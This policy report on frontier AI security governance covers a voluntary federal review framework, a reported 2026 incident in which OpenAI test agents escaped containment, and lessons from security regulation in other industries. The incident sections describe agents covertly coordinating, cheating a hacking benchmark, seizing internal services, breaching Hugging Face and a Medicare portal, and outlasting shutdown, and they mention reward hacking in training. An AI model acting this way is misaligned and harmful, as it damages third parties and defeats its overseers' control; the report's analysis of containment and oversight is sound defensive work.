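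Companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired early can point out requirements that nobody could test. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later judge its own advice, the kind of conflict that Congress tried to remove from financial auditing after Enron.

Choosing an auditor is also difficult, because few firms have the expertise and some already work for the companies. Nolan relays a report in The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems during a security test. The model had internet access because Irregular, which ran the test, had misconfigured the environment. Irregular said this was the same type of mistake Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and stressed that the model had not escaped a sealed environment. Irregular also audits AI developers, so someone should check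 the auditors' own precautions.

The audit results go to the board committee. The four layers don't require companies to send the results to the government or publish them, so the public may learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found. California could give some of the promises legal force indirectly. If a company writes its new controls into the safety framework that the state requires it to publish, it has to follow them or risk a penalty.

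### The case for voluntary terms

The best argument for the voluntary approach is its speed. The administration had a framework two months after the order, without needing Congress, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Officials can also revise a voluntary framework as models improve, whereas a legislature might take years to correct a threshold. BGR called the framework "a workable starting point", and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

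Supporters also worry about delaying products. If American models are seven or eight months ahead of Chinese ones, as Rosen and Covino estimate, a 90-day review could use up more than a third of that lead in the market, and a 30-day review about an eighth. These fractions somewhat overstate the loss, because a developer can continue its research during the review, unless the framework does keep its staff away from the model.

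The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its voluntary measures into law. Companies that have already hired auditors and written standards would find such a law easier to follow. Legislators could also see which measures had worked, if the companies disclosed enough to judge them.

### The dispute over secrecy

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Some secrecy is necessary because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers evaluate their own tools, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it.

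Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September. They accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework but asked it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

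Chilson and the letter's signatories have the better argument, because it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which agency runs a review or how a developer can appeal. Five Democratic senators asked about both on 3 August and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework in early September. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that were unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

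Secrecy also favours companies that took part in the talks. A start-up cannot prepare for a threshold it has never seen, and its customers may prefer a model they believe is government-approved, even though they would not know what the government had tested or what counted as passing. Conner also warns, in an article for the Center for American Progress, that officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. There is no evidence that they have done so, but it would be hard to detect under the present arrangement.

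### Why the exclusion of open models matters

The framework reportedly leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This is partly realistic, because nobody can recall published weights. The best open models are also Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has little to offer their developers. The consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

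That does not explain why an American developer shouldn't be able to submit an open model before publishing it. Before publication, the model's weights are as private as those of any closed model, and the developer could still act on a warning from the NSA. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could take part. In August, the administration was considering an extension to open models, according to The Daily Signal.

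### What happens to a company that refuses

Critics disagree about whether the voluntary terms are too weak or too strong. The written terms set no penalty for a company that refuses a review or a signatory that never hires an auditor. A developer could hide a dangerous model by not asking whether the model qualified.

Others think that companies cannot refuse in practice. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir points out that the threshold is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model qualifies only by approaching the government. The government also helps to choose who gets early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Campus Technology adds that federal contracts, research funding and export controls give officials leverage. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime",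 and the left-leaning Center for American Progress describes it in much the same way.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, fits this account but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. Still, a company that depends on federal contracts and wants to launch on time would take a considerable risk by refusing. The pressure is therefore strongest on the companies that were already cooperating, since a small developer with no government business has less to lose and a foreign one may have nothing to lose.

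Unwritten consequences are also a poor substitute for written ones. A company facing a published fine can work out how to avoid it and can challenge it in court, but one that fears losing a contract or an export permission may give officials whatever they ask for, including things unrelated to security. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants to put a civilian agency in charge of oversight, "where it can be seen and questioned".

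## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the proposals that followed

The voluntary federal framework covers models that are close to release. In July 2026, however, a model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. During an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face.

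### What the agents did and who noticed

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, got onto the internet and looked for the test's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold.

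Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible. Breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software also checked how they had found it.

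OpenAI reconstructed the events in an August technical report. Its staff had seen signs of trouble almost eight weeks before they understood what was happening.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got unauthorised internet access during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this at about the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service that supplied software to the tests | OpenAI staff investigated an alert but let the test continue |
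| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, closed the routes it knew of and restarted its hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet and found exposed Hugging Face login details | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI followed up an alert, linked the two break-ins on 20 July and said so publicly the next day |

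Hugging Face therefore found the attack before OpenAI, whose models were carrying it out. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared evidence. Login details OpenAI had found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

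The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a live product. At OpenAI, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

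Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident was described. But the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the models' behaviour and publish separately.

### The ordinary precautions that were missing

The software's makers did not know about some of the flaws the agents used, so installing updates promptly would not have protected against them. Other routine precautions would have made those flaws less useful to the agents. For example, many test runs shared one login to the internal service. If each run had used its own temporary login, as Gekker and colleagues recommend for agents generally, one compromised run would have exposed much less.

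The test environment had no direct internet connection but could reach a service that did. Once the agents controlled that service, no independent barrier stopped them. OpenAI has since added two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, so that a single failure should not let agents escape.

The worst failures were in how people handled the warnings. On 27 June, the on-call staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, a different group found that someone had taken over the internal service. The leaders of that response did not realize that agents were communicating through it, although another team had seen them do so in May. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet. Even with better software, someone would have needed to know about all three episodes and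 have the authority to halt the tests until they had an explanation.

OpenAI already offered customers who use its coding agents a second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Blocking all hacking would spoil a test of hacking, which was a reason to leave such safeguards off, but a reviewer could allow attacks on the practice target and block all others.

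A second case took much longer to be disclosed. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A government that learns of an intrusion three months late cannot change exposed passwords in time, or check what else the intruder accessed while the records are recent.

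### Why a security baseline has to keep agents in

Before July, most discussion of the danger was about hostile people. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, saying in April that "malicious actors" were using AI for phishing and malware. RAND's security levels likewise rank defences by the strength of the attacker trying to steal the weights. In July, the models ran on OpenAI's computers and sent commands out, so their weights did not have to be moved.

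Some protections against theft do little about this. A cap on outgoing data, for instance, still lets through the few kilobytes needed to attack a website. Other protections help with both problems. The sealed network in the SL5 draft would have removed the agents' route to the internet, even though the draft has no measures designed for misaligned models.

Companies also have less reason to invest in containment than in preventing theft, because a company loses its own investment when its weights are stolen, while much of the damage from escaped agents falls on others. This is a good argument for including containment in any compulsory baseline.

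On 12 November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, an example of what such a baseline might contain. The guidance is for organisations that test AI for hacking ability, especially with the model's safeguards reduced. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, give the agent short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

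The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In OpenAI's early experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when the company used the instructions and software it gives customers. Even so, if the rate fell from a hypothetical one run in ten to one in a thousand, a company that carried out 50,000 runs should still expect about 50 attempted attacks.

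Containment rules would need to cover outside testers as well as AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in which agents on a hacking test acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. The institute resumed most testing around the start of October.

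### Four proposals

The breach prompted or strengthened several proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. On 21 October OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for governments. On 16 November the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026).

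| Proposal | Who would set the rule | How anyone would check | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress, with the Homeland Security secretary deciding when to act | Companies report incidents | Order to slow or shut down a model; fines of up to $20 million a day |
| August open letter | Each signatory, for itself | None | None |
| OpenAI's October blueprint | Governments | Independent assessments and government tests before release | A failed test could delay a release |
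| EFF's November framework | Lawmakers, drawing on established security practice | Whether the company took reasonable precautions | Depends on the law they pass |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill for companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Possible grounds for an order include a model that evades shutdown, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

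In July, a federal order would probably have come too late. The secretary cannot order a company to stop something it has not noticed, and by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems. The duty to build the shutdown mechanism would have been more useful. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July but did not finish shutting down the affected family of models until 23 July, and it found one more copy running on 29 July. The company is now building tools to halt tests across all its systems. But a shutdown mechanism would not have helped in June, when staff could have stopped the test and chose not to.

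The fines would at least get executives' attention. A single day at the maximum is twenty times what California can charge for a violation.

#### The August letter

The letter asks every organisation to treat cyber defence with the urgency of an ongoing incident. It asks AI companies for funding, training, access to models and help with repairs. It asks governments to provide money and coordination and to "impose costs on attackers", although the attacker in the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier was a signatory's own software.

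The letter asks AI companies to make their agents traceable, but not to contain the models they test. Traceability might have shortened the July breach. If the agents' traffic had carried a reliable OpenAI identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it detected the agents. But agents that break out of a test may also remove their identifiers, and a company that ignores the letter faces no penalty.

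#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, companies that run models for others, companies that offer AI products, and users. It cites the July breach as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

A general duty to secure its systems might not have changed much, because OpenAI thought it was already doing so. On the day it disclosed the breach, OpenAI still described its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment". An assessment's result would have depended on whether the assessor could check that description. The policy described a test environment without direct internet access, but an assessor who searched the logs in June could have found agents that had been online since May.

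The blueprint is part of a wider programme. In September OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national rules, including incident reporting, independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Pre-release tests would not have covered the model that led the July attack, because OpenAI built it only for research. They would also require more hacking tests of the kind that went wrong. Writing for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases, and July's events support this view.

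#### EFF's framework

McKinney and Python argue that large technology companies tested AI on internet-connected systems without basic precautions that would probably have prevented the breaches. They add that the companies noticed most of the incidents only long afterwards because they monitored the tests poorly. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, their colleagues Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) had urged legislators in September to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

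This proposal addresses what went wrong more directly than the other three, because it concerns how companies run their tests. A company that expected to be held liable in court for a careless test would have had more reason to stop on 27 June. But courts and regulators usually apply a rule requiring reasonable precautions only after harm has occurred. Guidance like Australia's could set out beforehand which precautions count as reasonable.

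### Reporting the incidents that nearly cause harm

California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for a compulsory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. This is consistent with the law's definition, which counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with their competitors.

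GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and companies would have to keep the necessary records. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, because a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents.

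Requiring companies to report near misses might have done more to prevent the July breach than any of the four proposals. OpenAI knew on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service. If near misses had counted and New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, its report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if a regulator had not reacted in those three days, someone at OpenAI would have had to ask what other teams had seen in order to write the report, and might have found the warning from May before the tests restarted.

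### OpenAI's interest in the rules it proposes

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the blueprint's request that governments put advanced AI "into defenders' hands", because it sells advanced AI to defenders. It supplies its cyber models to security firms (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026) and advertises $1 billion in credits for a range of defensive products on its *Daybreak* page. Its technical report on the breach, which was OpenAI's own failure, also concluded that organisations need to use more AI for defence, a change that would bring the company customers.

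OpenAI's proposed duties could also burden its competitors. Companies that run models for others often run open models, which compete with OpenAI's, and small firms would find it harder to pay for assessments than OpenAI. The proposals could still be right. OpenAI is asking for binding rules on itself, and it published details of its mistakes that no American law required it to disclose. But legislators should ask whether each requirement would have affected what happened in July. Containment and independent assessment would pass that test more easily than government spending on defensive AI.

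### Whether known security practice is enough

Many security professionals think companies need to apply what they already know. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, says companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability. Others quoted in the article object to the more dramatic warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that a swarm of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how such an attack would work or survive a response.

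The July evidence largely supports this view, because separate logins, a second network barrier and a decision to stop in June are all old ideas. OpenAI itself wrote that the fundamentals of security matter as much as ever. But the right precautions are easier to identify after an investigation, and some of the flaws were previously unknown.

By contrast, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The breach offers some support for this view too. The agents passed discoveries between tests that were meant to be separate, so many agents could use a weakness that one had found. They also re-established contact within days of OpenAI's repairs, faster than most security teams plan for. AISI wants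 to help write technical standards but does not seek to make them compulsory.

The two camps are partly answering different questions, since a new law could require controls that mostly already exist. The people Johnson interviewed also complained about the lack of federal oversight and independent review. OpenAI knew about least privilege and network isolation before July, but no American rule required it to show that its tests used them.

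Existing practice has least to offer on training. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting round the limits of a task, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. An inspector who checked only the networks and logins would have missed it, because finding it requires reading records of what the models do during training. OpenAI examined millions of these records only after the breach.

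## What security rules achieved in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and small business

Governments have required companies in other industries to follow security rules for decades, with mixed results. That experience is useful because no AI security standard is old enough to have a track record. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) considered the effect of such measures so uncertain that they asked 24 experts which looked most promising.

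### How RAND compared eight older schemes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examined eight American schemes. They cover nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, classified information, defence contractors' networks and cloud services for federal agencies. The researchers picked schemes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether companies had to join. All eight apply mainly to organisations outside government, as an AI scheme would.

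The researchers also interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They mainly asked which protections AI companies struggle with and where the government could help. Relatively few of the 17 worked at an AI company at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office.

Every scheme had four elements:

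- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it
- security requirements
- a way to verify that companies meet them
- a way to enforce them

Mitch and colleagues conclude that schemes worked less well when one of these elements was weak. This is plausible, but every scheme they studied had all the elements, so they could not compare these schemes with one that lacked an element. The study also provides more evidence about compliance than about security. Few organisations publish enough about their breaches, so the researchers could not tell which approach protects best.

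### Nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Who checks | The commission's inspectors | The department's inspectors, until 2023 | The department's Office for Civil Rights |
| What follows a failure | Fines, publicity, loss of the operating licence | A plan to correct the fault by a deadline | Correction plans, fines, publicity, prison in extreme cases |
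| What went wrong | No breakdown in RAND's account | Outdated guidance, then an expired law | Too few investigators and narrow audits |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the strongest sanction of the three, because a plant cannot operate without its licence. Operators must report performance figures and any event that could compromise security, and the commission directs its inspections at operators with repeated or serious problems. It must estimate a new rule's costs and benefits before imposing it. But Mitch and colleagues did not measure how well the plants would withstand an attack, so the lack of reported failures isn't proof of good security.

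More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a chemical facility. Theft or sabotage there would mostly harm outsiders, which gives the owner too little reason to pay for prevention. The Department of Homeland Security therefore set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, for sites that held large enough quantities of high-risk chemicals. It let each site propose how to meet them. A university that kept such chemicals in one laboratory could secure that building instead of fencing the whole campus.

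However, a government audit in 2020 found that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some sites no longer considered it relevant. In 2023 the law behind the rules expired, and the department lost the power to enforce them. In the House's draft AI bill, the duty to publish a security plan also has an expiry date and could lapse in the same way.

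In health care, the regulator has too many organisations to watch. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of federal investigators fell by 30 percent while reported breaches and complaints rose sharply. At one point there were only 60 investigators, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the regulator's audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

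The health department publishes every breach that affects more than 500 people on a website nicknamed the "wall of shame". This publicity can put pressure on a hospital that depends on its patients' trust, but it may have less effect on a company whose customers have few alternatives.

### When companies vouch for themselves

For years the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess their own compliance. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records.

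The Defense Department had the same experience. It let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. Audits of a sample in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor login and had poor control of known software flaws. The department has since changed its certification scheme so that many contractors need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. Congress wants the department's future AI security rule to build on this scheme.

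Neither set of audits shows that contractors or hospitals lied. A small clinic may wrongly believe it complies because no one there understands the rules, and smaller health care providers reported difficulty with the risk assessments HIPAA requires. AI companies have more expertise than a clinic, but they also have more to lose from answering honestly if doing so would delay a model.

Independent checks can fail too. The payment card industry requires businesses that handle card data to have outside firms scan their systems for weaknesses. Researchers who tested the scanners found that some missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses still received certificates. The federal scheme for approving cloud services had sound rules but could not process applications fast enough, and some agencies used unapproved services instead of waiting.

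The electricity industry wrote voluntary reliability standards after a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry body eventually asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005 after a larger blackout. The industry still drafts the standards, but the federal government approves them and companies must comply. Even so, a later government review found that the cybersecurity standards left out some recognised good practice.

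Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties in any of these schemes. They usually give a company a deadline to correct the fault and punish it only if it ignores the deadline or breaks the rules repeatedly. The number of fines is therefore a poor measure of whether a scheme works.

### What Cyber Essentials prevents

The United Kingdom has tried harder to measure results. Since 2014 its Cyber Essentials scheme has certified organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, defences against malicious software, and prompt updates. An organisation can earn the basic certificate by answering a questionnaire that an outside assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

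In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues examined whether the five protections would stop attacks. They drew 200 software flaws at random from the 10,488 published over two years. They then studied the systems of four small firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality, and judged that an attacker could use 137 of the flaws against at least one of the firms. The five protections would fully counter 95 of these (69 percent), partly counter 40 (29 percent) and fail against two. For nearly all the partly countered flaws, protection depended on a supplier releasing a fix.

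The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) cites an earlier report on this work as showing that the protections mitigate 99 percent of flaws exploitable from the internet. That figure apparently counts partly countered flaws as successes. Nobody attacked the four firms, and Such and colleagues assumed that the firms would apply the protections almost perfectly. They also left out insiders, phishing emails and targeted attacks. Real organisations do worse, and *Mind the security gap* points to high-profile break-ins at British organisations that held the certificate at the time.

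For its own evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. It asked mostly about understanding and confidence instead of counting successful attacks, because these may be rare and victims may hide them. Of the holders, 91 percent said the scheme had made them more confident that they were protected against common attacks. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident, which Pye Tait attributed to overconfidence. Holders were also more worried about a successful attack, averaging 5.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.7 for organisations without a certificate. This may be a good sign, since people who know more about a danger often worry more.

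Insurance claims are closer to a measure of harm. According to the evaluation, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 percent fewer cyber claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, put the difference at 92 percent and said the government could now prove that the scheme worked. The NCSC, the agency that runs it with the government, also treats the gap as evidence that the scheme works.

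The gap is large enough to take seriously, and comparing organisations with the same policy removes some differences between them. But the comparison doesn't show how many claims the certificate prevented.

### Why certified firms may have fewer breaches anyway

Firms that get certified were probably more careful to begin with. Suppose there are 10,000 firms, half careful and half careless. In a year, attackers breach 1 percent of the careful firms and 10 percent of the careless ones, whether or not they are certified. Of the careful firms, 90 percent get certified, compared with only 10 percent of the careless ones.

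| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 4,500 firms, 45 breaches | 500 firms, 5 breaches |
| Careless firms | 500 firms, 50 breaches | 4,500 firms, 450 breaches |
| All firms | 5,000 firms, 95 breaches (1.9 percent) | 5,000 firms, 455 breaches (9.1 percent) |

In this example, certified firms have 79 percent fewer breaches even though the certificate has not prevented any, an effect statisticians call selection. An analyst could detect it by comparing careful firms that have the certificate with careful firms that don't, since both groups have a breach rate of 1 percent, but insurers cannot observe carefulness directly.

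The real scheme shows signs of selection. Holders told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have adopted the same protections without the certificate. The Record reported that fewer than 1 percent of eligible organisations were certified, so the holders are not typical. But 35 percent of the certificate holders surveyed said they joined mainly because a government contract required it, and these firms may not be unusually careful. Selection is therefore probably weaker than in the example, and the protections probably account for some of the gap. A better study would compare firms that joined only because of the contract rule with similar firms just outside it.

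Comparisons can also make protections look less effective than they are. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews many of the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities each year, and covered 794 organisations in 2025. Those that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their use of all five protections by their next interview. Someone looking at a single year might therefore find that well-protected organisations had suffered more attacks, and wrongly conclude that the protections were useless.

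The survey also found that 34 percent of organisations that had suffered a harmful incident reported only a harmless one at their next interview. These organisations may have improved their defences, or the second attack may have been weaker. An unusually bad year is also likely to be followed by a better one, even if an organisation changes nothing.

The same problem affects the evidence on exercises. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matches organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with the broker's records of American claims since 2010. In 2025 Marsh McLennan reported that organisations which regularly held tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13 percent less likely to suffer a material cyber event. This is a little surprising, because drills mainly prepare people to respond to events. Perhaps practised teams stop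 small intrusions before they become material, or perhaps organisations that hold drills are more careful in other ways.

### What a low number of breaches means

A company that reports few breaches may have good defences, but it may also face few attacks or fail to notice the ones that succeed. Here are three imaginary companies that each know of one breach a year:

| Company | Attacks a year | Share that succeed | Actual breaches | Share noticed | Known breaches |
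|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 percent | 2 | 50 percent | 1 |
| B | 10 | 20 percent | 2 | 50 percent | 1 |
| C | 100 | 20 percent | 20 | 5 percent | 1 |

Company A has good defences, B has attracted little interest from attackers, and C has lost data 19 times without knowing it. If C improved its monitoring enough to notice half its breaches, it would report about ten the next year and appear to have become less secure. A regulator that punished companies for each breach they reported would discourage this improvement.

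An organisation may report no incidents because it faced few attacks, defended itself well or failed to detect intrusions. The UK government survey sensibly treats such an organisation's ability to respond and recover as unknown. For a leading AI company, few attacks is the least likely explanation because its models are so valuable, but it is hard to tell good defence from poor detection. OpenAI's failure in July to notice what its own agents were doing shows that even a well-funded company can miss an intrusion.

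Penetration tests avoid much of this uncertainty because they don't rely on the company noticing an attack. Testers know how often they attacked, how often they got in and whether anyone noticed. If they tried 20 routes, succeeded with four and triggered one alarm, the company would know that both its defences and its detection had problems. The result applies only to the methods the testers used.

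### What carries over to AI companies

The evidence on self-reporting applies best to AI companies. Hospitals and defence contractors overstated their compliance under quite different rules, and AI companies have at least as much reason to do so. Guidance under the chemical rules took ten years to become outdated, but guidance for AI might take only one or two.

The shortage of inspectors should be easier to solve. A regulator with 60 investigators could assign ten to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September. But it would have to find 60 people who understood how to secure AI systems, and the companies it inspected would be trying to hire them too.

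The insurance figures are a poor guide to how well the same rules would protect AI companies. Pye Tait Consulting notes that Cyber Essentials doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks, although the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page says it helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". The scheme is meant to stop attackers who look for easy targets, like a thief trying front doors to see which are unlocked. An intelligence service that wants one particular model has no reason to move on when it finds a door locked, and can spend years looking for another way in. AI companies still need the basic protections, because without them a much weaker attacker could succeed.

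Of the three industries, nuclear power is the most similar to AI because it has relatively few operators and a serious failure would mostly harm people outside the company. But nuclear and chemical operators guard material they can weigh or count, and they have less of it after a theft, whereas an AI company still has all of its model weights after someone copies them. AI companies also do not need a federal licence to operate, so a regulator could not threaten to revoke one.

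There are too few leading AI companies for the kind of comparison that insurers make. Suppose each of six companies has a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and a new standard cuts this to 5 percent. The chance of a year without any theft would rise from 53 to 74 percent. Even if the companies detected every theft, a year without one would be more likely than not with or without the standard. It could take decades to show statistically that the standard had halved the risk, and both the companies and their attackers would have changed by then.

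### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI rather than recommending a single scheme. They argue that the choice should depend largely on how dangerous policymakers think the models are.

| Option | Who has to take part | What happens to a company that fails | RAND's rating of the security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory federal standards | Developers, with duties that grow with the computation used in training | Fines, public naming, a halt to training | High |
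| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Loss of federal business | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Nothing | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Every option would first require better technical standards. The researchers compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found no detailed standard for several important measures, including vetting investors and having testers repeatedly try to steal the model weights.

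The compulsory option would do the most to address the failures seen in other industries. Government teams would try to break into the companies that train the largest models, and inspectors would compare each company's security plan with what its staff did. Companies would have to report unauthorised access within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. Fines for systemic failures might start at $10 million, plus $5 million for each day the failure continued. The researchers suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent.

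This option has two weaknesses. It sorts developers by how much computation they use in training, so a model distilled from a stronger one might face lighter rules than its abilities justify. Its standards would also aim for only about SL3 to SL4, which would not stop the strongest states' top-priority operations, even though RAND describes the option as a defence against states.

The White House could set up authorisation for federal use sooner, because it could use procurement rules instead of a new law. But the researchers' example would require SL4 for models that handle law enforcement data and SL5 for models that handle secret or top secret data. The recent reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so neither company could qualify for either use. Agencies would have to do without the best models or grant exceptions, and frequent exceptions would leave companies with little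 reason to improve their security.

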